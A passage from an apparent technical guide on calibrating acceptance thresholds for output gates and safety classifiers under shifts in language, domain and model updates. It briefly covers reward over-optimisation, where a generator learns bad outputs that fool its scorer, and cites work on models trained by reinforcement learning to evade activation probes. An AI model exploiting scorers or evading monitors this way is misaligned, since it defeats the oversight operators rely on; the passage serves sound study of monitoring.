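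A developer can adapt the stopping rule to a gate by replacing the score with a calibrated probability q that the output is good, and by including the fallback. As before, let L be the cost of showing a bad output and r the cost of the fallback. Let W be the expected total cost of continuing to generate, including the cost of any bad output that the system eventually accepts. After a rejection, the system can choose the cheaper of the two, so it should accept an output when

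$$(1-q)L \le \min(W,r) \iff q \ge 1-\frac{\min(W,r)}{L}$$

If W is greater than r, continuing is worse than the fallback, so Chow's rule applies and the system should use the fallback immediately after a rejection. If W is less than r, the threshold is higher than it would be without retries. When L = 20r, the single-attempt threshold is 0.95, and it rises to 0.975 if W is half of r. This is consistent with Iyengar's finding that stricter thresholds are worthwhile when more attempts are available.

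The probability q must account for earlier rejections, because each one makes it more likely that the prompt is hard. A scorer given only the current output can't do this, so its gate will accept outputs too readily on later attempts.

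## Using one threshold on different kinds of input

A threshold fitted on last month's requests will keep working next month only if the requests are similar. But a chatbot may gain users who write in another language, or a company may start using its code reviewer on a much older codebase. Such changes can alter the gate's error rates even if the generator, the scorer and the threshold stay the same.

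### What can change

New inputs can disturb a gate in three ways. First, the distribution of scores can change while the scores stay calibrated. Suppose a calibrated scorer gives every output either 0.95 or 0.6, and the threshold is 0.9. On familiar topics, 80% of outputs score 0.95, but on a harder topic only 40% do. Accepted outputs are still bad 5% of the time, and a threshold from Chow's rule is still the right one. But the share of good outputs that the gate rejects rises from 14% to 49%, because many more good outputs now score 0.6. A team with a 15% limit on false rejects would far exceed it.

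The link between score and quality can also change. If outputs that score 0.95 on the new topic are good only 70% of the time, selective risk rises from 5% to 30%. If the distribution of scores stays the same, coverage does too, and the problem doesn't appear in the logs.

Finally, the base rate can change while the gate keeps passing the same share of good outputs and the same share of bad ones. The false-reject and false-accept rates then stay the same, but coverage and selective risk change, as in the earlier example with 1,000 drafts. If the gate passes a share a of good outputs and b of bad ones, a team can estimate the new base rate g from the coverage c alone:

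$$g=\frac{c-b}{a-b}$$

If the gate accepts 90% of good drafts and 20% of bad ones, a fall in coverage from 83% to 55% means that the share of good drafts has fallen from 90% to 50%. But this holds only if the two acceptance rates haven't changed, which the team can't check without labels. Coverage would also fall to 55% if 90% of drafts were still good and the gate had started rejecting 41% of them. Lowering the threshold would recover good drafts if the scorer has become too strict, but would show users even more bad ones if the drafts have got worse.

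| What changes | What stays the same | Measures affected | Visible without labels? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of scores | How often outputs with a given score are good | False rejects, false accepts, coverage and usually selective risk | Yes |
| Link between score and quality | Spread of scores | False rejects, false accepts, selective risk | No |
| Base rate | Pass rates for good and for bad outputs | Coverage, selective risk | Usually, but not the cause |

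Real changes often combine these. In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (2020), Kamath, Jia and Liang trained a model on one reading-comprehension dataset and tested it on a mix of questions from that dataset and others. The model was overconfident on the unfamiliar questions. With a threshold on its own probabilities, it could answer 48% of the questions at 80% accuracy. They then trained a separate scorer to predict the model's mistakes, including mistakes on a dataset outside the test mix. Using this scorer raised the share answered to 56% at the same accuracy.

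Newer models have the same problem. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) tested two small language models that choose from a list of options. After fine-tuning and a calibration correction, their probabilities were off by an average of 2 to 4 percentage points on familiar data and 8 to 17 points in new domains. Changing how common each class was did not reduce accuracy, although that test used an easier dataset. In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026), a correction based on token probabilities worked well on data like that used to fit it, but gave worse estimates than the uncorrected probabilities when applied to a different type of mathematics problem.

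### Safety classifiers on unfamiliar text

In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) tested how well a threshold carries over between 20 areas of regulation and company policy, including data protection, health privacy and financial rules. They fitted a probe on a one-billion-parameter model, along with its threshold, in one area and applied both to another, for all 380 ordered pairs. The probe ranked inputs almost as well in other areas (average AUROC 0.943) as in the original one (0.952).

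The threshold was less reliable. When set to flag 5% of compliant texts in the original area, it flagged a median of 7% elsewhere. At the 95th percentile of pairs, it flagged 26 to 31%. A Platt fit had the same weakness, with an average error of 2.3 percentage points in the original area and 15.6 elsewhere. Some of the spread is probably sampling noise, because the test sets had only 16 to 100 pairs of texts. With 16 compliant texts, one mistake produces a false-reject rate of 6%. But noise of that size can't easily explain rates near 30%.

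Sadhu and colleagues also ran several published safety classifiers, at their normal thresholds, on three sets of harmless prompts.

| Harmless prompts flagged | Ordinary instructions (Alpaca and Dolly) | Safe prompts with alarming words (XSTest) | Safe prompts designed to look harmful (OR-Bench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, 8B | 0.1% | 5.6% | 56.8% |
| WildGuard, 7B | 0.3% | 1.2% | 75.1% |

A developer who tested both classifiers only on ordinary instructions would conclude that they almost never make false rejects. OR-Bench is an extreme case, but a product for toxicologists or security engineers may get many harmless requests that look harmful.

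Less extreme differences between inputs also matter. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested five detectors of attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, each with four language models. For each of the 20 combinations, they set a threshold to flag 5% of 200 harmless prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions. With the same thresholds, 19 of the 20 combinations flagged more than 5% of 500 harmless prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Nineteen also flagged more than 5% of the harmless prompts from ToxicChat, another set of real users' prompts. One detector flagged between 12% and 27% of those prompts, depending on the language model.

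Setting the threshold on only 200 prompts made some overshoot likely. Tehabsim and colleagues calculate that chance could plausibly explain rates of up to about 9%, but most combinations exceeded that on ToxicChat. When they set one detector's threshold on an equally small sample of ToxicChat prompts instead, it flagged fewer harmless prompts, so the kind of prompt mattered more than the number. Two of the detectors had also used Dolly prompts as reference examples of harmless text, which probably gave other Dolly prompts unusually low scores. A team that sets its threshold on the scorer's training data can make the same mistake.

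A threshold that flags no legitimate inputs in one realistic dataset can flag many in another. Xiao (2026), in *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, tested a classifier meant to stop harmful instructions from spreading between AI agents by flagging AI-written email replies that overlap too much with earlier messages. Xiao collected 192 legitimate replies from each of two models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, and set a threshold for each model that allowed at most three of its replies to be flagged. The classifier flagged none. On 192 new legitimate replies per model, it flagged 7.8% of Luna's and 35.9% of Sol's. The new replies involved the same four types of task, such as quoting a record or acknowledging a message. However, Xiao had changed both the wording of the requests and the format of the records, and either change could have caused the increase.

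If Xiao had fixed the threshold in advance and the 192 replies had been independent, finding no flags among them would have shown with 95% confidence that the false-reject rate was below 1.6%. But the replies came from 24 request templates, eight from each. If replies from one template tend to pass or fail together, the evidence is closer to 24 independent cases, and the bound rises to about 12%. A 12% bound would cover Luna's result but not Sol's. When a team tests a threshold, the number of different situations in the labelled set can matter more than the number of outputs.

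### Translation scores across languages

Translation companies use quality estimation, in which a model scores a translation without comparing it to a human one. A company can publish the translations that score highly and send the rest to a translator. A single threshold works across many languages only if a given score indicates the same quality in each.

*XQ-MEval* (2026) tested this by adding known numbers of errors to good translations. It used GPT-4o to insert major errors, such as omissions or mistranslations, into professional translations from English into nine languages. Native speakers checked each error. The errors were then combined to produce translations with one to five errors in every language. The table gives average scores, multiplied by 100, from COMETKiwi-23, a widely used quality-estimation model.

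| Major errors | Chinese | Japanese | German |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.3 | 67.7 | 60.9 |
| 2 | 56.1 | 57.4 | 48.8 |
| 3 | 47.0 | 49.4 | 39.0 |
| 5 | 33.8 | 39.5 | 24.8 |

A threshold of 50 would accept a typical Japanese translation with two major errors but reject a typical German one with the same number. On average, Japanese translations with five errors scored slightly higher than German ones with three. The gap widens as quality falls, so subtracting a constant for each language wouldn't fully correct it. These errors were artificial, but similar gaps appeared in real translations into German and Russian. The size of the problem also depends on the scorer. Across the nine languages, average scores from the previous version of COMETKiwi varied by 2 to 4% of their mean, compared with 6 to 19% for the 2023 version.

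Training data can cause such gaps. *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* (2024) retrained COMET, a related model that learns from human ratings of translations, without the lowest-rated quarter of the English–German training examples. The average score for an unchanged set of German translations rose from 0.77 to 0.79, while the average for Chinese translations stayed at 0.77. The model had learned how good German translations usually are, and this affected its score for each one. If past systems translated badly into some language, a scorer trained on their output may give good new translations into that language scores that are too low.

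*Model-Based Quality Assessment for Massively Multilingual Parallel Data* (Ibrahim, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested nine scorers on professional translations between 204 language varieties, or 41,412 translation directions. Good translations should score close to 1 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the highest average from any scorer was only 0.62. Scores were much higher for languages that a scorer officially supports. For Qwen3-4B, a general language model used as a judge, the average was 0.85 when it supported both languages, 0.65 when it supported only the target language and 0.41 when it supported only the source. In 18% of directions, the professional translations averaged below 0.5 with every scorer.

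A fixed threshold would therefore reject many good translations in poorly supported languages. Ibrahim and colleagues tested no bad translations, so their results don't show whether a lower threshold would help. It would help only if bad translations in those languages score lower than good ones. Their suggestion to choose the scorer that gives professional translations the highest average is also risky. It doesn't test how scorers rate bad translations, so it would favor a scorer that gave everything the maximum score of 1.

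There is less evidence on subject areas such as law or medicine. *ROC Analysis for Evaluating Translation Quality Estimation Systems* (2026) recommends testing scorers separately in each area, because the link between score and quality may vary, but its analysis pools the areas. *Toward domain-specific machine translation and quality estimation systems* (2026) warns that the meaning of common cut-offs, such as a COMET score above 0.3, depends on the dataset as well as the language pair.

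Reward models and language model judges also score answers differently depending on the language. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) reports that these scorers tend to give higher scores in languages with less training data, so a single threshold could let through more bad answers in those languages. The differences were clearer for the worse answer in each pair, because many of the better answers already scored near the top of the scale. In *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025), reward models often gave inconsistent scores when the language of the prompt changed. One built on a Chinese company's model was most consistent in Chinese, while two others favoured English. The missing constant in reward scores allows such differences, since a prompt's language can shift all its scores.

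### A threshold for each group

The obvious remedy is to set a separate threshold for each language, subject or type of customer. To keep false rejects to a chosen rate, the team needs only good examples from each group. When Tehabsim and colleagues set one detector's thresholds on about 1,000 real users' prompts instead of on Dolly, its false-reject rate on other real prompts was 3.2 to 5.4%, close to the 5% target. The higher thresholds also let more bad prompts through.

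A limit on selective risk also requires bad examples, or at least data in which they could appear. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) compared a single threshold with separate thresholds for each difficulty level on school science questions. They set the thresholds to keep the error rate among accepted answers at or below 10%, using equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions, and then tested them on a mix in which half were hard. With a single threshold, the error rate exceeded 10% in 31 to 39% of trials, depending on the model. With separate thresholds, it exceeded 10% in 2% of trials for two models and 7% for the third.

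For these figures, Salem and colleagues defined difficulty by a different model's confidence. When they defined it by the same score the gate uses, the single threshold failed in up to 47% of trials, but that grouping is partly circular. Even when the mix did not change, the single threshold failed in 9 to 11% of trials, although their method should allow only 5%. They attribute this to the small calibration set. Another possible cause is that, like Dong and Shinnou, they tried many thresholds without correcting for the number of tests.

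For separate thresholds to meet the ceiling in every group at once, each group needs a stricter test. Salem and colleagues apply the Bonferroni correction across groups instead of thresholds. With 20 groups and a 1% ceiling at 95% confidence, each group needs 597 error-free accepted outputs instead of 299, or about 12,000 in total. A company that translates into 20 languages may be able to collect enough outputs, but one that translates into 200 probably can't.

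Salem and colleagues handle small groups with a hierarchy of thresholds. The gate first applies the threshold for the most specific group, such as hard biology questions. If that group has no certified threshold, or the output fails it, the gate applies the threshold for the broader group, and finally one for all questions. They calibrate each broader threshold only on outputs that the narrower ones did not accept, because those tend to come from harder questions.

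With the original mix of questions, this kept errors below the ceiling in every trial for two of the three models. But it greatly reduced coverage, from 85% with a single threshold to 48% for Qwen3-4B, and from 29% to 8% for Gemma-3-4B. Qwen3-4B's error rate fell from 7.0% to 1.8%, far below the permitted 10%.

The hierarchy also gives small groups limited protection. When a group has no threshold of its own, the broader threshold limits average risk over everyone it covers, and a small group's risk can be much higher than that average. Salem and colleagues give a group its own threshold only if it has at least 30 labelled examples. At a 10% risk ceiling, a single group needs 29 accepted outputs without an error. With five groups, each needs 44, so a group with 30 examples can't pass. If the team has never seen a group, or can't identify it from the request, a cautious choice is to use the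 fallback until the group has labels.

Some changes to the input are under the company's control, such as edits to the prompt template. When Salem and colleagues changed the template to ask for step-by-step reasoning, 20.3% of the answers accepted by the old threshold were wrong, twice the ceiling, even though coverage fell from 87% to 67%. A new threshold reduced errors to 6.7%, but coverage fell to 36%. Making the wording more formal made almost no difference. A team can't easily predict which prompt edits will matter, so it should test the threshold after each one.

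### Reusing labels from elsewhere

A team may be tempted to set a threshold using labels from another domain because it already has them. Salem and colleagues set thresholds for Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU-Pro, a harder test with ten options per question, and applied them to the science questions. They measured how many questions the gate could accept while aiming for at most 10% errors.

| New labels available | 25 | 50 | 100 | 250 | 500 |
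|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage using only new labels | 0% | 28% | 56% | 68% | 70% |
| Coverage using old and new labels together | 33% | 34% | 36% | 39% | 42% |
| Coverage using only old labels | 29% | 29% | 29% | 29% | 29% |

The old labels helped when there were almost no new ones. With 100 or more new labels, adding the old ones made the gate needlessly strict, because the old labels came from harder questions. If the old questions had been easier, adding their labels could have made the gate too lenient. For the other two models, the old threshold accepted nothing.

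In another test, a threshold was transferred from one set of open-ended questions to another, and every approach gave zero coverage. The gate accepted nothing even when Salem and colleagues used only labels from the new set. This suggests that the models or their scores weren't good enough to meet a 10% ceiling there, which is a more likely explanation than the paper's conclusion that the two sets are too different for a threshold to transfer.

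Reweighting makes old labels count according to how common similar inputs are now. If a kind of input x made up a share p_old(x) of the labelled set and makes up p_new(x) of current requests, each labelled example gets the weight

$$w(x)=\frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{old}}(x)}$$

The team then estimates selective risk as the total weight of bad accepted outputs divided by the total weight of all accepted outputs. This requires a sample of new inputs to estimate the weights, but no new labels. In the test above, it raised coverage from 29% to 38%, still far below the coverage reached with 100 new labels.

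Reweighting can correct for a new mix of familiar inputs, but it assumes that the link between score and quality hasn't changed for each kind of input. It also relies heavily on rare examples. Suppose 20 of 1,000 labelled translations are into Lao, and Lao then grows to half of all requests. Each Lao example gets a weight of 25, and the others about 0.5. The effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², falls from 1,000 to about 78. If the labelled set has no Lao at all, reweighting can't help.

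Another way to avoid new labels is to standardise scores within each language, by subtracting the language's average and dividing by its standard deviation. *XQ-MEval* does this with translations of known quality. This slightly improved the rank correlation between COMETKiwi-23's scores and true quality across the nine languages, from 0.38 to 0.40. A company that standardises with its own unlabelled translations instead assumes that the average translation is equally good in every language. The gate will then accept a similar share in each language, even if the translations into one of them are terrible.

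### Adjusting the threshold as labels arrive

A team that keeps labelling a sample of outputs can also let the threshold move. Gibbs and Candès proposed a method of this kind in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021). For a gate with a false-reject budget α, a simple version updates the threshold t after each output that reviewers judge to be good:

$$t_{\text{next}} = t+\gamma(\alpha-r)$$

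Here r is 1 if the gate rejected the output and 0 if it accepted it, and γ sets the size of the steps. A false reject lowers the threshold, and each good output that passes raises it slightly. If the gate rejects R of the first T good outputs, the threshold has moved by γ(αT − R) in total, so

$$\frac{R}{T}=\alpha-\frac{t_{\text{end}}-t_{\text{start}}}{\gamma T}$$

If scores lie between 0 and 1, the threshold can't move far outside that range, and the last term shrinks as T grows. With γ = 0.01 and 10,000 good outputs, the false-reject rate is within about one percentage point of the budget, however the inputs change.

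The guarantee covers only the long-run average. With a 5% target for false rejects and a step size of γ = 0.01, lowering the threshold by 0.2 takes at least 22 false rejects, and raising it by 0.2 takes at least 400 good outputs that pass. The gate can make many errors while the threshold adjusts. It can also reject 9% of good outputs in one language and 1% in another while meeting a 5% average, so small groups may never benefit. A separate running threshold for each language would solve this, but a language with ten labelled outputs a month would take years to adjust.

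The reviewers also need to see a random sample of rejected outputs, or the team won't learn about false rejects. If the team instead limits the share of requests where a bad output is accepted, it needs labels only for accepted outputs, because rejected outputs can't add to that share.

### Whether separate thresholds are fair

A single threshold can set different standards of quality for different languages, even though it looks neutral. With COMETKiwi-23, more errors pass the same threshold in Japanese than in German. Separate thresholds can correct this by requiring the same quality in both languages, which makes them fairer by that measure.

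The choice is harder when the generator really is worse for one group. Suppose the gate from the 1,000-draft example handles two languages, with 90% good drafts in one and 50% in the other. Good drafts have the same chance of passing in either language, but selective risk is 2.4% in the first and 18% in the second. To reduce the 18% to 2.4%, the gate would have to pass good drafts about 40 times as often as bad ones. With most scorers, that requires a much stricter threshold, which rejects many more good drafts in the language that already has fewer. The team can equalise the risk that an accepted draft is bad or the chance that a good draft passes, but usually not both.

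A gate can also meet a risk limit in every group while serving some groups poorly, because a gate that rejects everything from a group makes no false accepts there. Salem and colleagues report no excess risk in any group for Gemma-3-4B, but note that this result is based on very few answers. A team that sets separate thresholds should therefore compare coverage and false rejects between groups, as well as selective risk. If one group gets far fewer answers at the same risk, changing the threshold can only trade refusals for errors, and the group needs a better generator or scorer.

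## Keeping a threshold when a model is updated

Updating a model can suddenly change a gate's error rates, even if users keep making the same kinds of requests. A new generator produces different outputs for the scorer to rate, while a new scorer gives the same outputs different scores. If the scorer is a probe on the generator's activations, updating the generator changes both the outputs and how the probe scores them.

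### A new generator

A stronger generator makes fewer mistakes, but those that remain may be harder for a scorer to detect. Iyengar tested this with 19 reward models on MATH-500 answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. For 16 of the 19, a fixed threshold passed a larger share of the 70B model's wrong answers than of the 8B model's. If the generator made no difference, a split this uneven would occur about 0.4% of the time.

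Iyengar then gave each generator its own threshold, set so that 90% of its correct answers passed. The larger model's wrong answers now passed more often than the smaller model's for only 9 of the 19 reward models, about as many as expected by chance. The larger model's correct answers had also been scoring higher, so more of its answers, right or wrong, had passed the fixed threshold.

Suppose scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, around a mean of 2 for good outputs and 0 for bad ones. A threshold of 0.72 accepts 90% of the good outputs and 24% of the bad ones. If a new generator's outputs all score half a point higher, the same threshold accepts 96% of the good ones and 41% of the bad ones. The scorer still separates good from bad equally well, so the ROC curve is unchanged and only the operating point has moved. Raising the threshold to 1.22 restores the original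 rates.

The experiment compared only two generators from the same family, on one dataset. Re-setting the threshold this way also requires examples of the new generator's good outputs. These are easy to find for mathematics problems with known answers, but most products would need people to judge the outputs.

On the HumanEval programming problems, Iyengar found that 1.5% of wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, passed the standard tests, compared with 31% of those from GPT-4o. Across 17 models, the rank correlation between a model's accuracy and the share of its wrong programs that passed was 0.97. A gate that already requires a program to pass every test has no threshold to raise, so the team can make it stricter only by adding tests.

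Users may still see fewer wrong programs after the upgrade. Suppose the weak model gets 10% of programs right, the strong one gets 85% right, and every correct program passes. At the pass rates above, about 12% of the weak model's accepted programs are wrong, compared with 5% of the strong model's. Weak tests matter more on hard prompts, especially with retries, because the limit on accuracy depends on the ratio of the pass rate for good programs to the pass rate for bad ones. That ratio falls from about 67 for the weak model to about 3 for the strong one.

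### A generator trained on the gate's own score

An upgrade is riskier if the developer trained the new generator to get high scores from the gate's own scorer. LaMDA's developers did something similar when they used the gate's scorers to select training data. Reinforcement learning goes further. It usually maximises the average score minus a penalty for moving away from the old generator. If β is the weight of that penalty, the best possible solution is

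$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)\,e^{s(x,y)/\beta}$$

where π is the probability that a generator writes output y for request x, and s is the score. The multiplier depends only on the score, so for a given request, outputs with a particular score are as likely to be good as before. But high-scoring outputs become much more common, including any bad ones that fool the scorer.

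In the invented example below, one in 1,000 of the old generator's outputs is bad but gets a very high score.

| | Score | Old generator | Light training (β = 1) | Heavy training (β = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good outputs | 2 | 60% | 85% | 17% |
| Ordinary bad outputs | 0 | 39.9% | 8% | 0.2% |
| Bad outputs that fool the scorer | 6 | 0.1% | 8% | 83% |
| Selective risk at a threshold of 1 | | 0.2% | 8% | 83% |

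Light training raises the share of good outputs from 60% to 85%, but it also raises selective risk from 0.2% to 8%. With heavier training, most accepted outputs are bad. The average score keeps rising throughout. Re-setting the threshold can't fix this, because a stricter one would reject the good outputs before the bad ones that score 6. The problem is hard to predict from the old labels, because 1,000 labelled outputs from the old generator would contain only about one of these high-scoring failures.

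Eisenstein and colleagues found that combining reward models reduced over-optimisation but did not eliminate it, because the models shared some of their errors. A team can also use one scorer for training and another for the gate, which helps to the extent that the two make different mistakes. In either case, the team needs fresh labels on the new generator's highest-scoring outputs, where these failures would appear.

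### A new scorer

Replacing the scorer can make the old threshold meaningless even if the new scorer ranks outputs better. *When to Assist and What to Suggest* (Talukder and Haque, 2026) compares six candidate gate models for an assistant that listens to a conversation and occasionally offers its user a hint of one to three words. At each pause, before the assistant writes a hint, the gate decides whether one is needed. It therefore scores the need for a hint rather than the hint itself, but its threshold works the same way.

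The test conversations contained 28,058 pauses, about 12% of which needed a hint. For each gate model, Talukder and Haque found the threshold that kept false alarms (hints at pauses that didn't need one) within a chosen limit.

| Gate model | Threshold for 2% false alarms | Threshold for 10% false alarms | Needed hints triggered at the 2% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-360M | 0.725 | 0.370 | 69% |
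| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.710 | 0.350 | 70% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.680 | 0.360 | 74% |
| RoBERTa-large | 0.640 | 0.445 | 77% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.355 | 0.100 | 66% |
| Gemma-3-270M | 0.205 | 0.060 | 55% |

The thresholds for a 2% false-alarm budget differ by a factor of 3.5 across models. In the worst case, using another model's threshold lowered Gemma-3-270M's F1 by 28.0 points. Re-setting the threshold corrects the false-alarm rate, but the share of needed hints still depends on the model.

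A team can't convert one scorer's thresholds to another's by adding or multiplying by a constant. SmolLM2-360M needs a higher threshold than RoBERTa-large for a maximum error rate of 2%, but a lower one for 10%. The team has to measure the new scorer at the error rate it intends to use.

Retraining a model can change the threshold it needs, even when the architecture stays the same. For a 2% budget, one version of RoBERTa-large needed a threshold of 0.640, while another, trained with a different method on conversations of the same length, needed 0.820.

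RoBERTa-large ranked the pauses best but had the worst-calibrated probabilities. They were off by 30 percentage points on average, compared with 4 for Gemma-3-1B. A team that sets its threshold with Chow's rule could therefore make worse decisions after switching to a scorer that ranks better, unless it also corrects the new probabilities.

### A scorer that reads the generator's activations

Updating a generator can change a probe's score for the same prompt, because the new version represents the prompt differently. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, trained probes to detect harmful prompts and set each threshold to flag 1% of benign ones. They then replaced the underlying model with a later version without changing the probe or threshold. They tested 16 updates of public models with up to nine billion parameters, two of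 them on two datasets, for a total of 18 comparisons.

The share of benign prompts that were flagged at least doubled in 10 of the 18 comparisons, fell by more than half in one, and changed less in the other seven. In the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. AUROC never changed by more than 0.006. The table shows five of the updates.

| Update | Change in false-reject rate | Harmful prompts caught | AUROC |
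|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base model to chat model | × 17.4 | 40% → 79% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, base models | × 3.2 | 42% → 57% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| Mistral-7B chat model, v0.1 to v0.2 | × 0.055 | 74% → 37% | 0.978 → 0.973 |
| Qwen2-7B to Qwen2.5-7B, chat models | × 1.03 | 74% → 70% | 0.979 → 0.975 |
| OLMo-2-7B, between two later training stages | × 1.05 | 83% → 84% | 0.986 → 0.986 |

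The first column shows the average ratio across 1,000 random splits of the benign prompts, so its worst case, 17.4, differs from 15.12 divided by 1.01. The effect of updating the Mistral chat model to version 0.2 would be especially easy to miss, because the probe caught half as many harmful prompts as before, but users would have noticed only that it flagged fewer harmless ones.

Large changes occurred in eight of nine comparisons in the first group, where most updates turned a base model into a chat model, and in three of nine in the second, where most updates were to models that already followed instructions. The second group is closer to the updates a company would make to a live product. But Shire and Kim also formatted the prompts differently in the two groups, so the type of update may not explain the whole difference.

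Even a small update can push a probe's false-positive rate well above its target. After 25 steps of fine-tuning Mistral-7B on a safety dataset, a probe on the worst-affected layer flagged benign prompts at 21 times the target rate. After the same amount of training on general instructions, the rate was 1.6 times the target.

AUROC misses these changes because it stays the same if every score rises by the same amount, even though more benign prompts then cross the threshold. Shire and Kim estimate the share that does so from the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the benign scores, with Φ as the cumulative normal distribution and T as the threshold:

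$$\text{estimated false-reject rate}=1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{T-\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

If scores are normally distributed, a threshold that flags 1% of outputs is 2.33 standard deviations above the mean. If the mean then rises by half a standard deviation, the same threshold flags 3.4%. If the mean stays the same but the standard deviation grows by 20%, it flags 2.6%. A threshold that flags 5% is somewhat less sensitive proportionally, and the same half-deviation rise in the mean increases its rate to 12.6%.

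The researchers compared this estimate before and after each update in the first group, at every layer they tested. The comparison detected 92% of the cases in which the real rate had at least doubled or halved, and raised no false alarm in 90% of the others. Counting how many stored benign prompts exceeded the old threshold did about as well, with 94% and 89%. A check based on AUROC detected only 2% of the large changes.

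To correct the threshold, Shire and Kim ran 1,000 stored benign prompts through the updated model and moved the threshold so that it again flagged 1% of them. On other benign prompts, this brought the false-reject rate to between 0.98 and 1.02 times the target in all nine comparisons in the first group. The method needs no new labels, but a team has to keep the prompts, not just their old scores. Resetting the threshold doesn't restore the old detection rate. In the worst-case Mistral update, the probe caught 40% of harmful prompts before the update and 35% after the threshold was reset.

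The method works only if the stored prompts come from the same population as those originally used to set the threshold. Shire and Kim cite a concurrent study in which re-setting the threshold on benign prompts from elsewhere missed the target. The sample must also be free of harmful prompts, because a 1% threshold on 1,000 prompts depends on the ten or so highest scores. When Shire and Kim replaced ten of the prompts with high-scoring harmful ones, the new threshold caught less than 2% of harmful prompts.

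Their experiments kept the prompts fixed. An update changes more for a probe that judges outputs, because the updated model also writes different answers. The team can run stored answers through the updated model to see how the probe's scores have moved, but it needs answers the updated model has written to set the threshold.

Training against the score is a risk for probes too. Shire and Kim cite *RL-Obfuscation* (Gupta and Jenner, 2025), which found that probes scoring individual tokens are highly vulnerable when reinforcement learning trains the model to avoid detection. Probes that combined information across tokens were less vulnerable.

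### How providers handle updates

OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model behind its moderation service, and its moderation guide warns that rules based on the category scores "may need recalibration over time". The service also returns a yes-or-no flag, for which OpenAI chooses the cut-off. The guide recommends starting with that flag and treating the scores as signals for the developer's own policy, rather than as an automatic decision to block.

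OpenAI released the current moderation model in September 2024 and promised in Kivlichan's announcement, *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model*, that scores would be "significantly more consistent across future moderation models". OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) still describes the 2024 version, so developers seem to have had little chance to test that promise. The guide's code examples request "omni-moderation-latest" instead of a dated version, so a developer who copies them should record which version produced the scores used to set a threshold.

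Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, ran a service called ORES that scored edits by how likely they were to damage an article. Developers didn't have to choose a new threshold after each model update, because their tools could request one by specifying the performance they needed (Halfaker and Geiger, 2019). A bot that automatically reverted edits could request "maximum recall @ precision >= 0.9", which returned the threshold that caught the most damaging edits while at least 90% of the flagged edits were damaging. A tool for human reviewers could instead request the threshold that flagged the fewest edits while catching at least 75% of the damaging ones.

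The service answered these requests using each model's test results. When Wikimedia deployed a new model, it increased the version number. The software that runs Wikipedia checked for this change and requested new thresholds, so its developers didn't have to update them by hand.

Developers couldn't assume that a score threshold equalled the precision it would give. Wikimedia Phabricator's *More/better model information and "threshold optimizations"* (2017) explained that a threshold of 0.93 gave about 95% precision, while catching 90% of damaging edits required a threshold of only 0.09. Aiming for high precision could also mean missing most damaging edits. In Wikimedia Phabricator's *Fine-tune and finalize ORES score ranges for the Quality and Intent filters* (2016), a 90% precision target required a threshold of 0.94 and caught only 8.3% of them.

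Some tools still used fixed cut-offs. Krinkle (2019), in *Improve ORES threshold based current precision/recall*, noted that one patrolling tool used a cut-off of 0.45. When the model for damaging edits was unavailable, the tool applied the same cut-off to a model that predicted whether an edit would be reverted. Krinkle proposed basing the cut-off on current precision and recall instead.

An update can also leave a model with no threshold that meets the target. After one update, the model that judged whether edits on Finnish Wikipedia were made in good faith could not reach even 15% precision at any threshold. *Updated ORES models can no longer satisfy configured threshold requirements*, on Wikimedia Phabricator, reports that some filters disappeared from the list of recent changes and others became useless. Developers noticed only because a separate page displayed warnings. The update also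 affected models for Hebrew, Persian and Russian. A system that requests thresholds automatically therefore needs an alert and a fallback for when no threshold meets the target.

A provider can convert each new model's scores to a stable scale so that developers can keep the same threshold through updates. Shire and Kim describe a method by Berlin (2026) that does this for security detectors. At each release, it uses the new model's scores on benign examples to calibrate the false-positive rate. The method needs representative benign examples, and it doesn't keep the detection rate constant.

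### Updating the scorer step by step

Suppose a team wants to replace its scorer and has stored 10,000 recent outputs, of which the old gate accepted 8,300. The team runs the new scorer on all 10,000 and sets a provisional threshold that also accepts 8,300. This is a reasonable starting point because both gates receive the same outputs, and so the same share of good ones.

The two gates will give different results for some outputs. Because both accept the same total, the number of outputs that newly pass equals the number that newly fail. If 300 newly pass and 300 newly fail, the team can compare the gates by labelling only those 600.

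Suppose the old gate accepted 200 bad outputs. If 90 of the 300 newly rejected outputs are bad, and 30 of the 300 newly accepted ones are, the new gate accepts 140 bad outputs. Selective risk falls from 2.4% to 1.7%, and coverage stays the same. If there are more bad outputs among the newly accepted than among the newly rejected, the new scorer is worse at this accept rate.

The team then needs a fresh random sample of outputs, because the stored ones may be out of date or may have been in the new scorer's training data. It should label both accepted and rejected outputs to estimate selective risk and false rejects. The 600 disagreements aren't enough for this because they show only how the gates differ.

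### Why matching the accept rate can mislead

When the generator is updated, the team needs outputs from the new version to check the threshold. It can run the new generator on stored requests and score the results without showing them to users. The team shouldn't automatically change the threshold to restore the old accept rate.

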